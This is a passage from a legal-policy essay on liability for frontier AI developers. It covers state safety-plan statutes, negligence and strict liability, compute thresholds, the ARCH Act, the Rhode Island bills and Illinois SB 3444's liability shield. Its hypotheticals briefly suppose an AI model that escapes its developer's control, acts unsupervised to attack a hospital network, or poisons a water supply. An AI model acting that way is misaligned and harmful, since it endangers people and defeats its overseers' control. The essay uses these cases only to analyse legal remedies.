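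Late reporting is an intermediate case. Suppose a developer learns that its model has escaped control and injured someone, tells nobody, and the same flaw causes a death ten days later. The developer has missed the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois but not the 15-day deadline in California. If the first incident already posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states allow only 24 hours. The family would still have to show that a prompt report would have led somebody to prevent the death.

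Developers can also object more generally that New York and Illinois refused to create private claims, and that treating a breach as automatic negligence (negligence per se) arguably creates one indirectly. The claimant can answer that negligence claims existed before the AI statute, which expressly preserves existing remedies. The claimant's answer seems stronger, but courts have had little chance to consider it because California's law is less than a year old and the other two are not yet in force. Even a judge who rejected negligence per se could let the jury consider the breach as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

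### Safety plans quoted against the companies that wrote them

Plaintiffs' lawyers have long cited companies' internal rules against them, and courts have been wary of this because it punishes firms that set themselves high standards. New York's highest court held in *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992) that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself, and is not evidence of negligence if the rule required more than reasonable care.

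The new laws weaken that defence because they turn the company's plan into a legal obligation. Greenberg Traurig warns that developers could face exposure wherever their practice departs from their published commitments. The firm is writing about state penalties, but the same departure would help a private claimant. If system A's developer promised outside testing and skipped it, the claimant could argue that it broke a statutory duty, not just an internal policy.

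Developers can respond by promising less. In California and Illinois, the plan must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, which leaves room for vague statements of principle. In New York, the plan must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, so it may be more useful in court. A developer can also weaken its plan later, but all three states require it to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. A claimant would have a dated record of when the developer dropped a precaution and what reason it gave.

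A plaintiff will have more trouble getting incident reports, which all three states exempt from public records requests. The exemption covers the government's copies, so once she has sued, she can ask the court to order the developer to hand over its own. Illinois's audits should be more helpful. From 2028, an outside auditor must report each year on whether a large developer has substantially complied. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report and keep the full one for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

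A company that claims to follow a safety policy but doesn't may also face false advertising claims under federal or state law, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. Training compute could matter to such a claim if the policy promises stronger protection for more capable models and the court uses compute to judge which protections the company had promised. But the federal advertising statute mostly helps competitors, and consumer protection laws suit customers who paid for a misdescribed product better than bystanders hurt by one.

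### When the developer followed the rules

A developer that has complied with every requirement will naturally tell the jury so. In all three states, compliance is not a complete defence, because under the statute it does not relieve anyone of duties under other law. The findings in the Californian and New York texts add that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. These findings impose no duty, but they make it hard to argue that the legislature thought disclosure was enough.

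Compliance is also fairly weak evidence of care when the developer wrote the plan it complied with. The statutes require developers to describe how they incorporate industry best practice, but an industry's practice can be careless. In 1928 two tugboats without working radios to receive weather warnings lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner responsible, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. If every leading developer tested its models for one day before release, a court could still decide that a careful developer would have tested for a month.

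The defence may still work in part. A favourable audit would make it harder to prove that the developer acted recklessly, which claimants generally must do to win punitive damages, the extra sums awarded to punish a defendant. Some states go further. Colorado, for example, presumes that a product is not defective if it complied with the applicable government standards. The state has no frontier safety law of this kind, but developers sued there could try to rely on national standards if Congress passed them.

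### When the model is below the line

System B's developer owes none of these duties. If someone sues, the developer may argue that three legislatures considered which models were dangerous enough to regulate and left out those trained with 10^24 FLOP.

The statutes give little support to that argument. The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which is a reason about cost. It also found that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might then need further legislation. California and Illinois even encourage developers to report critical incidents involving models below the threshold. The revenue test is clearer evidence, since a model doesn't become safer when its developer's revenue falls from $501 million to $499 million.

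So the makers of systems B, C and D owe the same reasonable care as before. But people injured by these systems may have no published safety plan, audit or statutory breach to cite. They must prove carelessness from documents they obtain during the lawsuit, while someone injured by system A can start with public ones.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine who is covered. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify it. Under a compute threshold, developers can predict coverage more easily than outsiders can verify it. Only the legislature can change the definitions.

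### Compute as evidence without a statute

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests several ways a court could use training compute as a sign of risk where no statute sets a threshold.

If a company has voluntarily and publicly committed to security testing, a court might find that the commitment created a duty of care, and then use the model's training compute to help decide how much security was necessary. Other people's actions can also be foreseeable, because the developer of a very large model should expect that some people might misuse it and that sophisticated thieves might try to steal it. Weak protection of the model's parameters would then be easier to call careless. The Food and Drug Administration might also treat a large change in the compute behind a medical device's software as one sign that the device needs a new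 review, though the article that raises this idea calls it speculative.

A classic test of negligence shows where compute would fit. Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the tugboat decision, proposed in 1947 that a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it would reduce the probability of the accident, and L is the loss. Suppose outside testing of system A would have cost $2 million and each of the 120 deaths is valued at $10 million, so L is $1.2 billion. Skipping the tests was careless if they would have reduced the probability of the disaster by more than 2/1,200, or about 0.17 percentage points.

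Compute is evidence about P, but not about B or L. If system A was far larger than any earlier model, its developer had no safety record to rely on and would struggle to show that testing would have reduced the risk by less than 0.17%. The developer of a model of ordinary size could point to dozens of similar models that had caused no disaster. This reasoning gives the wrong answer for system B, which used ordinary compute but got its abilities from system A. A court should look at system B's test scores and the source of its training data instead.

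Some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, so a developer might argue that nobody could have predicted the one that caused the harm. That defense would often fail, because negligence law generally requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not its exact course. A developer that knows large models tend to acquire unexpected abilities also has a reason to test for them.

Evidence of how much compute was used in training helps claimants more than defendants, because a small training run does little to show that a model was harmless. It is most useful where other evidence is missing, for example because the developer never tested its model. If the developer did run tests, the results are better evidence of what it knew, and a jury has less need to infer anything from the amount of compute.

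## Compute thresholds that make developers strictly liable

Evidence of a large training run can help an injured person prove that a developer was careless. Some campaigners and legislators want to go further and make developers above a compute threshold pay for certain harms however careful they were. Their drafts differ in what the threshold applies to, how much harm has to occur and what the claimant still has to prove.

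### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute published its ARCH Act in July 2026. Under this model bill by Tsalidis, a state would declare that developing, training and releasing a frontier AI model is an abnormally dangerous activity. A frontier AI developer would then be strictly liable for any catastrophic harm the model caused, which means at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
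- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

The deaths don't have to come from one disaster, because the Act adds up the deaths that a single developer's models cause over any twelve months. Suppose a system gives hospitals advice about medicines and its mistakes kill two people a week. After fifty weeks, 100 people have died and the developer is strictly liable. The first victim's family could not have brought this claim when the accident happened. To bring it later, they would have to prove that the same developer's models caused 99 other deaths, which the developer is most likely to know about. The Act gives them six years from the discovery of the injury to sue.

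Only frontier AI developers would be liable under the Act. It exempts independent deployers, distributors, cloud providers, suppliers of tools and data, end users and accredited universities, though they remain liable under other law. A developer could not use a contract to pass the cost to its customers or to force victims into arbitration. The attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, but that cap would not apply when infrastructure is disrupted.

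The Act applies if a victim lives in the state, if some of the harm occurs there, or if people there can buy or use the model. Read literally, it would therefore apply one state's law to a disaster on the other side of the country, and a court might find that unconstitutional.

### Whose training run counts

The Act defines a frontier AI developer as someone who has conducted or directed a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP and who develops, maintains or controls a frontier AI model. The model itself must have ability in at least two domains of human cognitive activity, such as language and planning, and be capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, but its definition sets no compute threshold. The 10^26 figure is in square brackets, like the blank for the state's name, so each state could choose its own threshold.

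The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a two-page summary of the Act, instead applies the test to the model, describing covered models as general-purpose systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

System A is covered under both the summary and the Act's text. System B is covered under neither, because the startup that distilled it has never done a training run above 10^24 FLOP. The two versions would give different results if A's own developer used 10^24 FLOP to distill A into a small model that killed 120 people. Under the summary, the developer would not be strictly liable, because the small model was trained with a hundredth of the required compute. Under the Act's text, the developer would be strictly liable, because its earlier training run satisfies the compute test.

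Under Tsalidis's companion product liability bill, meeting either test is enough. A frontier AI developer is anyone who has passed 10^26 FLOP or who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The bill also sets a lower bar for the model, which only has to be capable of causing a death, a substantial injury, severe psychological harm or significant disruption of infrastructure if it ran without meaningful human control. System B may well meet that description, in which case the bill covers the startup even without a large training run.

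| Wording | System A | System B, made by a startup | The same small model, made by A's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act, text | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| ARCH Act, summary | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Product liability bill | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The table assumes that each model passes the relevant capability test.

The Act's text applies the compute threshold to the developer, which is better than the summary's test on the model. Developers often distill small models from their large ones, and a test on the model would let them escape strict liability for the small ones. But the text has no time limit, so a firm that crossed the threshold in 2026 would still be covered in 2036, when training runs of that size may be ordinary. It also treats two identical small models differently if a covered firm trained one and a startup trained the other, although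 its rules on chains of developers might make the covered firm liable for the startup's model too.

Because of the "or" in the product liability bill, the compute test matters only for a firm that once trained a model on that scale and no longer develops, maintains or controls a frontier model, perhaps because it sold the model. The bill has wider coverage than the ARCH Act, but the claimant has to prove a defect, which the ARCH Act does not require.

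### The tiered proposals of 2024

The Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), a set of recommendations to the US Congress, suggested strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems trained with more than, for example, 10^25 FLOP, or of systems with equivalent capability. Developers of systems between that threshold and a lower one, for example 10^23 FLOP, would face a rebuttable presumption of negligence. Systems built for a single field would stay under that field's ordinary rules. The proposal set no minimum harm, so a single death would have been enough for liability.

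The institute did not want to rely on compute alone. Its threshold for the most advanced systems was roughly 10^25 FLOP, or 100 billion parameters, or two trillion tokens of training data, or a set score on a benchmark, and any one of these would do. The figures fit together badly. A model that just reached both the parameter and the token thresholds would take

6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

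to train, about an eighth of the compute threshold. If system B used 150 tokens per parameter, it learned from about five trillion tokens, and its developer would be strictly liable because of the token count. On compute alone, the startup would face only the presumption of negligence.

The institute estimated in June 2024 that fewer than ten systems were above 10^25 FLOP. A year later, Epoch AI listed 33. In the ARCH Act, the institute raised the compute threshold tenfold, dropped the middle tier and added a requirement of catastrophic harm.

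The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model federal law in April 2024. According to *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a commentator's section-by-section reading, the law would sort AI models into tiers of concern. A model would initially be low-concern if its final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP and medium-concern if it used that much or more. The high-concern tier was based on capability, and covered models with at least one ability that could pose a major security risk and models at or near the frontier.

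Developers of medium-concern models would have had to test them every month and stop training if a model scored 80% on any of the listed benchmarks. High-concern models would have needed permits, and the regulator could have required insurance. System B, with exactly 10^24 FLOP, would just have reached the medium-concern tier. System C, with 10^23, would have started in the low-concern tier even if its proteins were dangerous.

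These tiers governed testing and permits. The commentary separately describes a duty of care and strict liability for AI developers, with possible punitive damages and an exception for "bona fide error". If courts read that exception to excuse every honest mistake by a careful developer, the rule would be close to negligence. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) announced a revised version that kept the civil liability reform and based permits on private audits.

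### Rhode Island's bill, with and without a threshold

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, the same two conditions as in California's vetoed SB 1047. It set no minimum amount of harm, but it limited strict liability to injuries to people who were not users of the model. Strict liability also applied only if the model's conduct would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human adult had done it, and if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended or reasonably anticipated that conduct.

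Suppose system A drives the delivery van and hits the cyclist after running a red light. A human driver who did that would be negligent, so A's developer is liable even if it tested the model thoroughly. If the cyclist swerved into the van's path and no careful driver could have stopped, the developer owes nothing. It could also defend itself by proving that A met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The rule resembles the one that makes employers liable for their employees' negligence.

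The Rhode Island bill therefore covers different disasters from the ARCH Act. If a terrorist uses system A to make a weapon that kills 120 people, the Rhode Island rule does not apply because the user intended the harm. The ARCH Act has no such exception. If A poisons a water supply that its user asked it to manage, both could apply. The sponsors said they wanted to close a gap in liability for accidental harm that no user intended, according to What's Up Newp, a local news site. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, supported the bill on the same site, calling it "balanced" and "innovation-friendly".

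The cost conditions left a gap. A fine-tuned copy of a covered model stayed covered only if the fine-tuning cost no more than $1 million, and it counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, fine-tuning with 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, so the resulting model would have met neither test, and nobody would have been strictly liable for it under the bill.

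BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists the Senate's companion bill as dead on 20 June 2025. Representative Carson introduced a new bill in February 2026, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), which has no compute or cost threshold. It applies to anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system, and users can claim too. It would cover the makers of systems A, B and C, but not the maker of D, who trained nothing. The condition that the model behaved wrongly limits who is liable, as the threshold did in the 2025 bill.

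The new version also gives developers more protection. Proof that the model met the human standard of care becomes an "absolute defense" to liability, including under the common law and existing statutes. Suppose a model reads scans as well as a careful radiologist, but its developer ignores a known fault that it could have fixed in a day. If a patient dies because of the fault, the family would ordinarily have a negligence claim, which this defence could block. It is unclear whom the defence protects, because the drafters deleted the definition of "covered model" but still use the term in the defence.

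| Proposal | Who is covered | Smallest harm | What the claimant must show besides causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Developers with a run above 10^26 and a capable general-purpose model | 100 deaths, or one of the other catastrophic harms | Nothing about fault |
| Product liability bill | Developers with either of these, plus distributors and deployers | Any | A defect |
| Future of Life Institute, 2024 | Developers above about 10^25, or with an equivalent model | Any | Nothing about fault |
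| Rhode Island, 2025 | Developers above 10^26 and $100 million | One injured non-user | Conduct that would be wrongful in a human and that no user expected |
| Rhode Island, 2026 | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system | One injury | Conduct that would be wrongful in a human, without fault by the user |

### Is training a frontier model like storing explosives?

The argument for the ARCH Act has four premises.

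1. Training and releasing a very powerful model leaves a serious risk of disaster even when the developer takes reasonable care.
2. The activity is not in common use.
3. The law already makes people who carry on uncommon activities with that kind of risk pay for the harm they cause, whether or not they were careful.
4. A training run above 10^26 FLOP picks out the developers who carry on this activity.

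If all four are true, developers above the threshold should be strictly liable. The third premise is the safest. It comes from the common law, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners, summarises in its Restatements. Courts often follow these but don't have to. As the Future of Life Institute paraphrases section 20 of the third Restatement of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and grave risk of injury or damage "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". The risk can be grave because harm is likely or because it would be severe.

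To support its claim about remaining risk, the institute cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, about half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The institute also compares frontier models to nuclear power plants, where an accident is unlikely but would be terrible. The survey shows that fear of disaster is common among experts, but they were guessing about future AI, and their answers are weak evidence of the risk from a particular model in 2026 whose developer tested it properly. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail, but nobody can yet do this for a model.

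The words "by all actors" are a bigger problem, because they literally include the people who use the model. If a terrorist uses system A to build a weapon, reasonable care by everyone would have prevented the attack, because a careful person would not build the weapon. Similarly, American courts have mostly refused to treat gun-making as abnormally dangerous, since the danger comes from the misuse of guns. The institute's bioweapon example therefore fits the Restatement badly. A model that attacks a hospital network even though its developer and user were both careful fits much better. So does Rhode Island's rule, which excludes misuse.

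Common usage is also debatable. The institute argues that only a handful of companies can train such models. But the Restatement's commentary treats electric wires and gas mains as common, even if one company runs them all, because they reach most buildings in a community. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. A court could reasonably find that training frontier models is rare but relying on them is common, so the answer might depend on whether it looked at training or release. The number of companies training models above 10^26 FLOP is also growing, which weakens the institute's argument each year if the threshold stays fixed.

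Legislatures can change the common law, so a state could pass the ARCH Act even if training a model fails the Restatement's test. But the Act's findings describe the Act as an application of a "settled rule", which overstates how settled the law is on misuse.

The premise about the threshold is the weakest. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, and system B shows what a fixed threshold misses.

### Weil's case and the defence of negligence

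Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He objects to negligence mainly because courts ask a narrow question. If he hits somebody with his SUV, a court will ask whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to treat AI the same way, so a developer that does all the standard testing would probably escape liability if somebody got round the safeguards to run a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

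In 2024 Anthropic proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to it. Weil replied that AI safety is an unsolved problem, so best practice may not be good enough. The careful choice may be to withhold the model until better methods exist, but a developer will seriously consider this only if it expects to pay for the harm whether or not it followed best practice.

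Strict liability and negligence give developers different incentives to take precautions that a court can't see. Suppose that, after all the usual tests, system A still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 120 people. At $10 million a death, the expected loss is $1.2 million. The developer's engineers think that $500,000 of unusual research would halve the risk, reducing the expected loss by $600,000. Under strict liability the developer pays for the research, because it costs less than the expected liability it removes. Under negligence the developer may skip it, because no outsider would know the research was possible and no claimant could prove that skipping it was careless.

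Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, has argued for negligence over strict liability. His article with van der Merwe and Anderljung sets out the general duty of reasonable care on which that view rests. The duty covers systems A, B, C and D without a threshold, and applying it does not require deciding which AI activities are abnormally dangerous.

A defender of negligence can also answer the SUV example. Reasonable care doesn't always mean industry practice, as the case of the tugboats without radios showed. And releasing a model is a single large decision that leaves a record of meetings and test results, so a court can examine it much more easily than a person's reasons for a car trip. If A's engineers reported that the safeguards were easy to defeat, a victim's family could argue that releasing the model was itself careless. Weil may still be right about what happens in practice,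 because the family would have to find that report and persuade a jury.

The harder problem for strict liability is that a developer pays for the harm but does not collect all of the benefit. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI calls the effect on innovation the strongest argument against strict liability, but argues that a system with more social value than social cost should still be profitable. Weil argues much the same and adds that customers can share the cost through higher prices.

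But the medical adviser that kills two people a week might also prevent 1,000 deaths a year by catching doctors' mistakes. At $10 million a death, its developer would owe about $1 billion a year for the 104 people killed, and couldn't charge anything like $10 billion for the lives saved. The developer might withdraw the product, even though it saves about 900 more people a year than it kills. Weil accepts elsewhere in the essay that firms provide too little of anything whose benefits they can't capture, though he applies this to safety research.

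The ARCH Act's twelve-month total is hard to defend, at least for ordinary accidents. The Rhode Island bills handle those accidents better, because a developer pays nothing if its model performed as carefully as a human would in the same job. The objection that liability deters innovation is much weaker for sudden disasters. The expected liability of $1.2 million is trivial for a firm that earns billions, and it becomes large only if the risk is large, in which case the developer should hesitate.

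Strict liability also deters less when the damage would exceed everything the developer owns. Weil proposes punitive damages after a near miss, meaning a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. If there are n near misses for every catastrophe and the most a developer can pay or insure is M, punitive damages can cover a loss of up to n × M. A million deaths at $10 million each is a loss of $10 trillion, so if M is $10 billion, covering it would take 1,000 near misses per catastrophe. With only ten, the damages would cover a hundredth of the loss.

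The ARCH Act applies only after 100 deaths, so an accident in which a misbehaving model killed one person and nearly killed thousands would still be an ordinary negligence or product liability case.

Weil's arguments in the essay also contain no compute threshold. His reasons for strict liability apply to any system whose makers don't understand it well enough to make it safe, which could include system B.

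### What a compute test adds after the accident

A court needs a proxy for danger less than a regulator does, because it hears the case after the harm has happened.

The problem is worse in the ARCH Act, because the compute test can only remove defendants. A claimant who proves that a model caused 100 deaths has also proved that it was capable of causing them, so the capability test adds nothing. The Act already excludes single-task tools. The compute test also excludes a general-purpose model that caused a catastrophe if its developer never ran anything above 10^26 FLOP. That developer may be small, which might be a reason for leniency, but its model was plainly dangerous enough.

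Supporters can reply that liability also matters before an accident, since the Future of Life Institute argues that strict liability gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. This is a good argument for strict liability, but it applies equally without the compute test. A law could make every developer strictly liable if its general-purpose model killed 100 people, and they would all know this before training. The startup behind system B would then have the same incentive as A's developer, an incentive it lacks under the threshold.

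Insurance is a better reason to use compute. Damages of $1.2 billion would bankrupt the startup, so strict liability would change its behaviour very little and its victims would get almost nothing. A legislature could require developers to buy insurance before release, but it would need to know in advance who had to buy it and how much. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause, so the two belong together. Training compute could be a first guide to who needs insurance until somebody tests the model.

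Insurers would want much more than a compute figure. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on liability rules from nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare to propose comprehensive safety documentation. Such records would help insurers set premiums and courts assign blame. The ARCH Act does not require insurance. If a state added that requirement, it could use a compute threshold to determine which developers had to insure, while strict liability depended only on the harm.

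The remaining reply is that a compute threshold gives legal certainty, since a developer can check its own training records in advance. This mostly helps developers below the threshold, who know that the Act will not apply to them. A developer above it still doesn't know whether its model will be capable of a catastrophe. An injured person gets less certainty, because outsiders' compute estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or more, and the Act contains no presumption that a large developer has passed 10^26 FLOP. Adding one would be easy, since the developer knows how much compute it used.

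### The jump at the line

Suppose two firms have never trained a large model. One plans a run of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the other a run of 1.01 × 10^26, about 2% larger. Each model will have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1.2 billion disaster even though its developer takes reasonable care. Under the ARCH Act, the firm with the larger run has an expected liability of $12 million, while the other has none because its victims would have to prove negligence and could not.

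The second firm can save the $12 million by trimming its run. On the scale that Ho and colleagues fitted to the Llama models, this costs

0.168 × ln(1.01/0.99) ≈ 0.003

points of capability, compared with a gap of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The model would be almost as capable, and presumably almost as dangerous, but its victims would have a much weaker claim.

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute warned Congress that a threshold based on a single proxy would miss risky models as training became more efficient, and would encourage developers to game it. It also objected to the idea that the risks of artificial general intelligence begin only beyond a "defining, rigid threshold", and described a spectrum of capability instead. The ARCH Act's compute test is open to the same criticism.

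The harm the jump can do is limited. The largest developers passed 10^26 FLOP some time ago, and the Act counts any run a developer has ever made, so only firms that have never crossed the threshold can gain by staying under it. The jump would also be considerably smaller if a state passed the product liability bill as well, because someone harmed by a model below the threshold could then win by proving a defect, without having to show carelessness.

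A middle tier would reduce the jump in liability at a compute threshold. Under the institute's 2024 proposal, a developer between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP that kept good records could rebut the presumption of negligence, so crossing the lower line would cost a careful firm little. But a careful developer that crossed the upper line would go from owing nothing to paying for all the harm. A legislature could make this increase gradual by having the developer's share of the damages rise with its compute, but then people harmed by a developer just above the line would recover only part of their losses.

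The requirement of 100 deaths creates another jump in liability. If system A kills 99 people in a year, each family has to prove negligence or a defect. If one more person dies within the twelve months, all 100 families can claim without proving either, so the developer has a strong reason to dispute whether A caused the last death. The common law sets no minimum number of victims. A firm that stores explosives in a residential street is liable for a single broken leg, because strict liability depends on the danger of the activity. If training system A is as dangerous as the ARCH Act declares, a family's claim to compensation should not depend on how many other people died.

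## Compute thresholds that shield developers from liability

Illinois's SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, would do the opposite of the ARCH Act. It would shield developers of very large models from liability even for catastrophes caused by their carelessness.

### Which developers and which disasters

Illinois's SB 3444 defines a frontier model as one that takes more than 10^26 operations to train or has a compute cost above $100 million. California's vetoed SB 1047 required both, so cheaper chips would extend the shield to more developers under SB 3444 than under a test like California's. The cost test adds little, because at the 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer would normally pass the operations test first.

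The developer of such a model "shall not be held liable for critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it meets some publication conditions. Recklessness generally means knowingly disregarding a serious risk, so the shield covers a developer that negligently failed to notice a danger. The shield isn't limited to negligence claims, so it would presumably also block product liability and strict liability claims.

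A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm must result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

Suppose the makers of systems A and C both sell access without checking who their customers are, and in each case a terrorist uses the model to design a toxin that kills 120 people. If A's maker, which earns billions, has published the right documents, the victims' families have no claim against it. System C took only 10^23 operations to train, so its maker has no shield and the families can sue it for negligence. They will probably collect little, because C's maker is a small laboratory.

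The table assumes that the developer was careless but not reckless and that it met the publication conditions.

| What happened | Model above the threshold | Model below it |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist's toxin kills one person | Family can sue | Family can sue |
| The toxin kills 120 people | Barred | Families can sue |
| The model, running unsupervised, attacks a hospital network and 120 patients die | Barred | Families can sue |
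| A hacker directs the model in the same attack | Families can sue | Families can sue |
| 120 patients die after doctors follow the model's dosing advice | Families can sue | Families can sue |

The shield protects the developer when its model attacks a hospital unsupervised, but not when a hacker uses the model to do it. This is backwards, because a developer has more influence over what its model does unsupervised than over what a hacker does with it. Rhode Island's bills use almost the same test, whether the model's conduct would be wrongful in a human, as a reason to hold the developer liable.

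The number of victims has a similarly odd effect under SB 3444. If damages were $10 million per death, a careless developer whose model killed 99 people and injured nobody else would owe $990 million, but it would owe nothing if the model killed one more. The developer would therefore try to prove that its model caused the hundredth death, which it would have every reason to deny under the ARCH Act.

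### What the developer does in return

The immunity is in a section headed "Frontier model transparency". To qualify, a developer must publish a safety and security protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release that summarises the developer's risk assessments and what it did about the risks it found.

The protocol must summarise, among other things, how the developer tests for critical harms, which results would count as a critical risk, how it protects unreleased parameters and how it will monitor the model. The bill sets no minimum standard for any of these. Developers must state "whether and how" they use outside assessors, so one that uses none can say so and still qualify. They may redact trade secrets from both documents, and nobody audits either. They have to follow the protocol only "prior to the release", so a developer that promised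 to monitor its model and carelessly failed to do so would keep the shield.

A developer can avoid even these conditions in several ways. It need not publish anything for a new model if it doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference in capability or risk from a model it has already evaluated in a similar way. And if it has produced a substantially similar protocol, either of two agreements would put it in compliance:

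- It can agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the article on codes of practice.
- It can sign an agreement with a federal agency that gives the agency access to its models, helps it assess dangers such as cyber and biological risks, and lets the government release information about evaluations of public models.

Under the first route, the developer must agree to the European requirements, but the text doesn't require it to obey them. The second route doesn't require the model to pass the agency's evaluation. The developer must certify the federal agreement to the Illinois attorney general. A false certificate would violate the Act, but the Act sets no penalty.

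Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework also counts toward immunity. If an Illinois court found California's SB 53 similar enough, large developers would receive immunity for obeying a law they already have to follow.

The drafting also leaves some room for argument about recklessness. A developer that takes the European or federal route is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", which also withholds the shield from reckless developers. A defence lawyer could therefore claim that the agreement satisfies the recklessness condition as well. A court would probably reject this claim, since signing an agreement does not make past conduct less reckless. It is also unclear who has the burden of proof. Because the immunity applies only if the developer was not reckless, a claimant could argue that the developer has to prove that it was not.

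### OpenAI's support and its retreat

OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its Global Affairs team, testified against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to PPC Land (2026), which relays reporting by Wired and Politico. A spokesperson said the approach focused on "reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" while letting people and businesses use the technology.

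Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis (2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*) that a good transparency law should "not provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that supported a rival bill, cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question as he described it didn't mention any conditions on the exemption, so the poll shows only that blanket immunity is unpopular. Cunningham himself told Politico that "sweeping liability relief" was highly unlikely to survive in the final version.

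In May, OpenAI changed its account of its support for the bill. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate. She said the company had testified for the bill because it helped align state rules with emerging national standards, and had not addressed the safe harbour. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that the sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

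The explanation is hard to accept, because SB 3444 makes publishing a safety plan a condition of immunity, not a requirement. Without the safe harbour, a developer that published nothing would face no consequences under the Act, so there was very little else in the bill for OpenAI to support.

According to the Illinois General Assembly's record, the committee's deadline moved three times, from 27 March to 22 May, before the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee without a recorded committee vote. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the bill with safety duties and audits, which became law in July.

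### Ruinous damages, safety plans and uniform rules

SB 3444 was badly drafted, but a better shield might still be worth having. One argument for a shield is that damages after a disaster could ruin a developer, and juries are too unpredictable for developers to plan around. Dean Ball, a policy writer, notes in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that American law has limited liability for COVID vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers, and he thinks this helped those technologies grow. He compares tort litigation to a casino in which a few lucky claimants win large settlements.

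Liability could ruin some developers, but SB 3444 protects the wrong ones. A $1.2 billion judgment would be a serious loss for the maker of system A, but it would bankrupt the startup behind system B, which the bill does not shield. Rocket companies are also a poor precedent, because US law requires them to insure against claims by injured bystanders.

A shield could also encourage developers to write and publish safety plans, which is a reasonable idea where the law can't require them. But California, New York and Illinois have all since required plans from the largest developers without taking away anyone's right to sue. The uniform rules OpenAI wants don't require a shield either, since states can agree on what a safety plan must contain without changing liability. A shield in one state wouldn't produce uniformity, because a court in Indiana could still apply Indiana law to deaths that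 occurred there.

### Ball's case for contracts

Ball thinks a contract is the best way for two parties doing business to divide the cost of foreseeable harms. He proposes that AI systems negotiate a separate contract for every use of an AI agent, because lawyers are too slow and expensive to do it. One system would represent the developer and another the customer, and the terms would depend on the risk. A florist might get generous cover against the agent's mistakes, and a hospital much less. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance, and developers who took part would receive a shield from tort claims.

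The scheme helps customers, who would know in advance what they would be paid. It does much less for a cyclist hit by an AI-driven van, because she has no contract with anyone. Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for third parties. A reader commented on the essay that the terms a bystander would accept depend on what she could claim without a contract. If the law gives her nothing, the developer and the delivery firm have little reason to pay for a clause that protects her. The reader also pointed out that the developer can reduce the risk far more easily than a bystander can.

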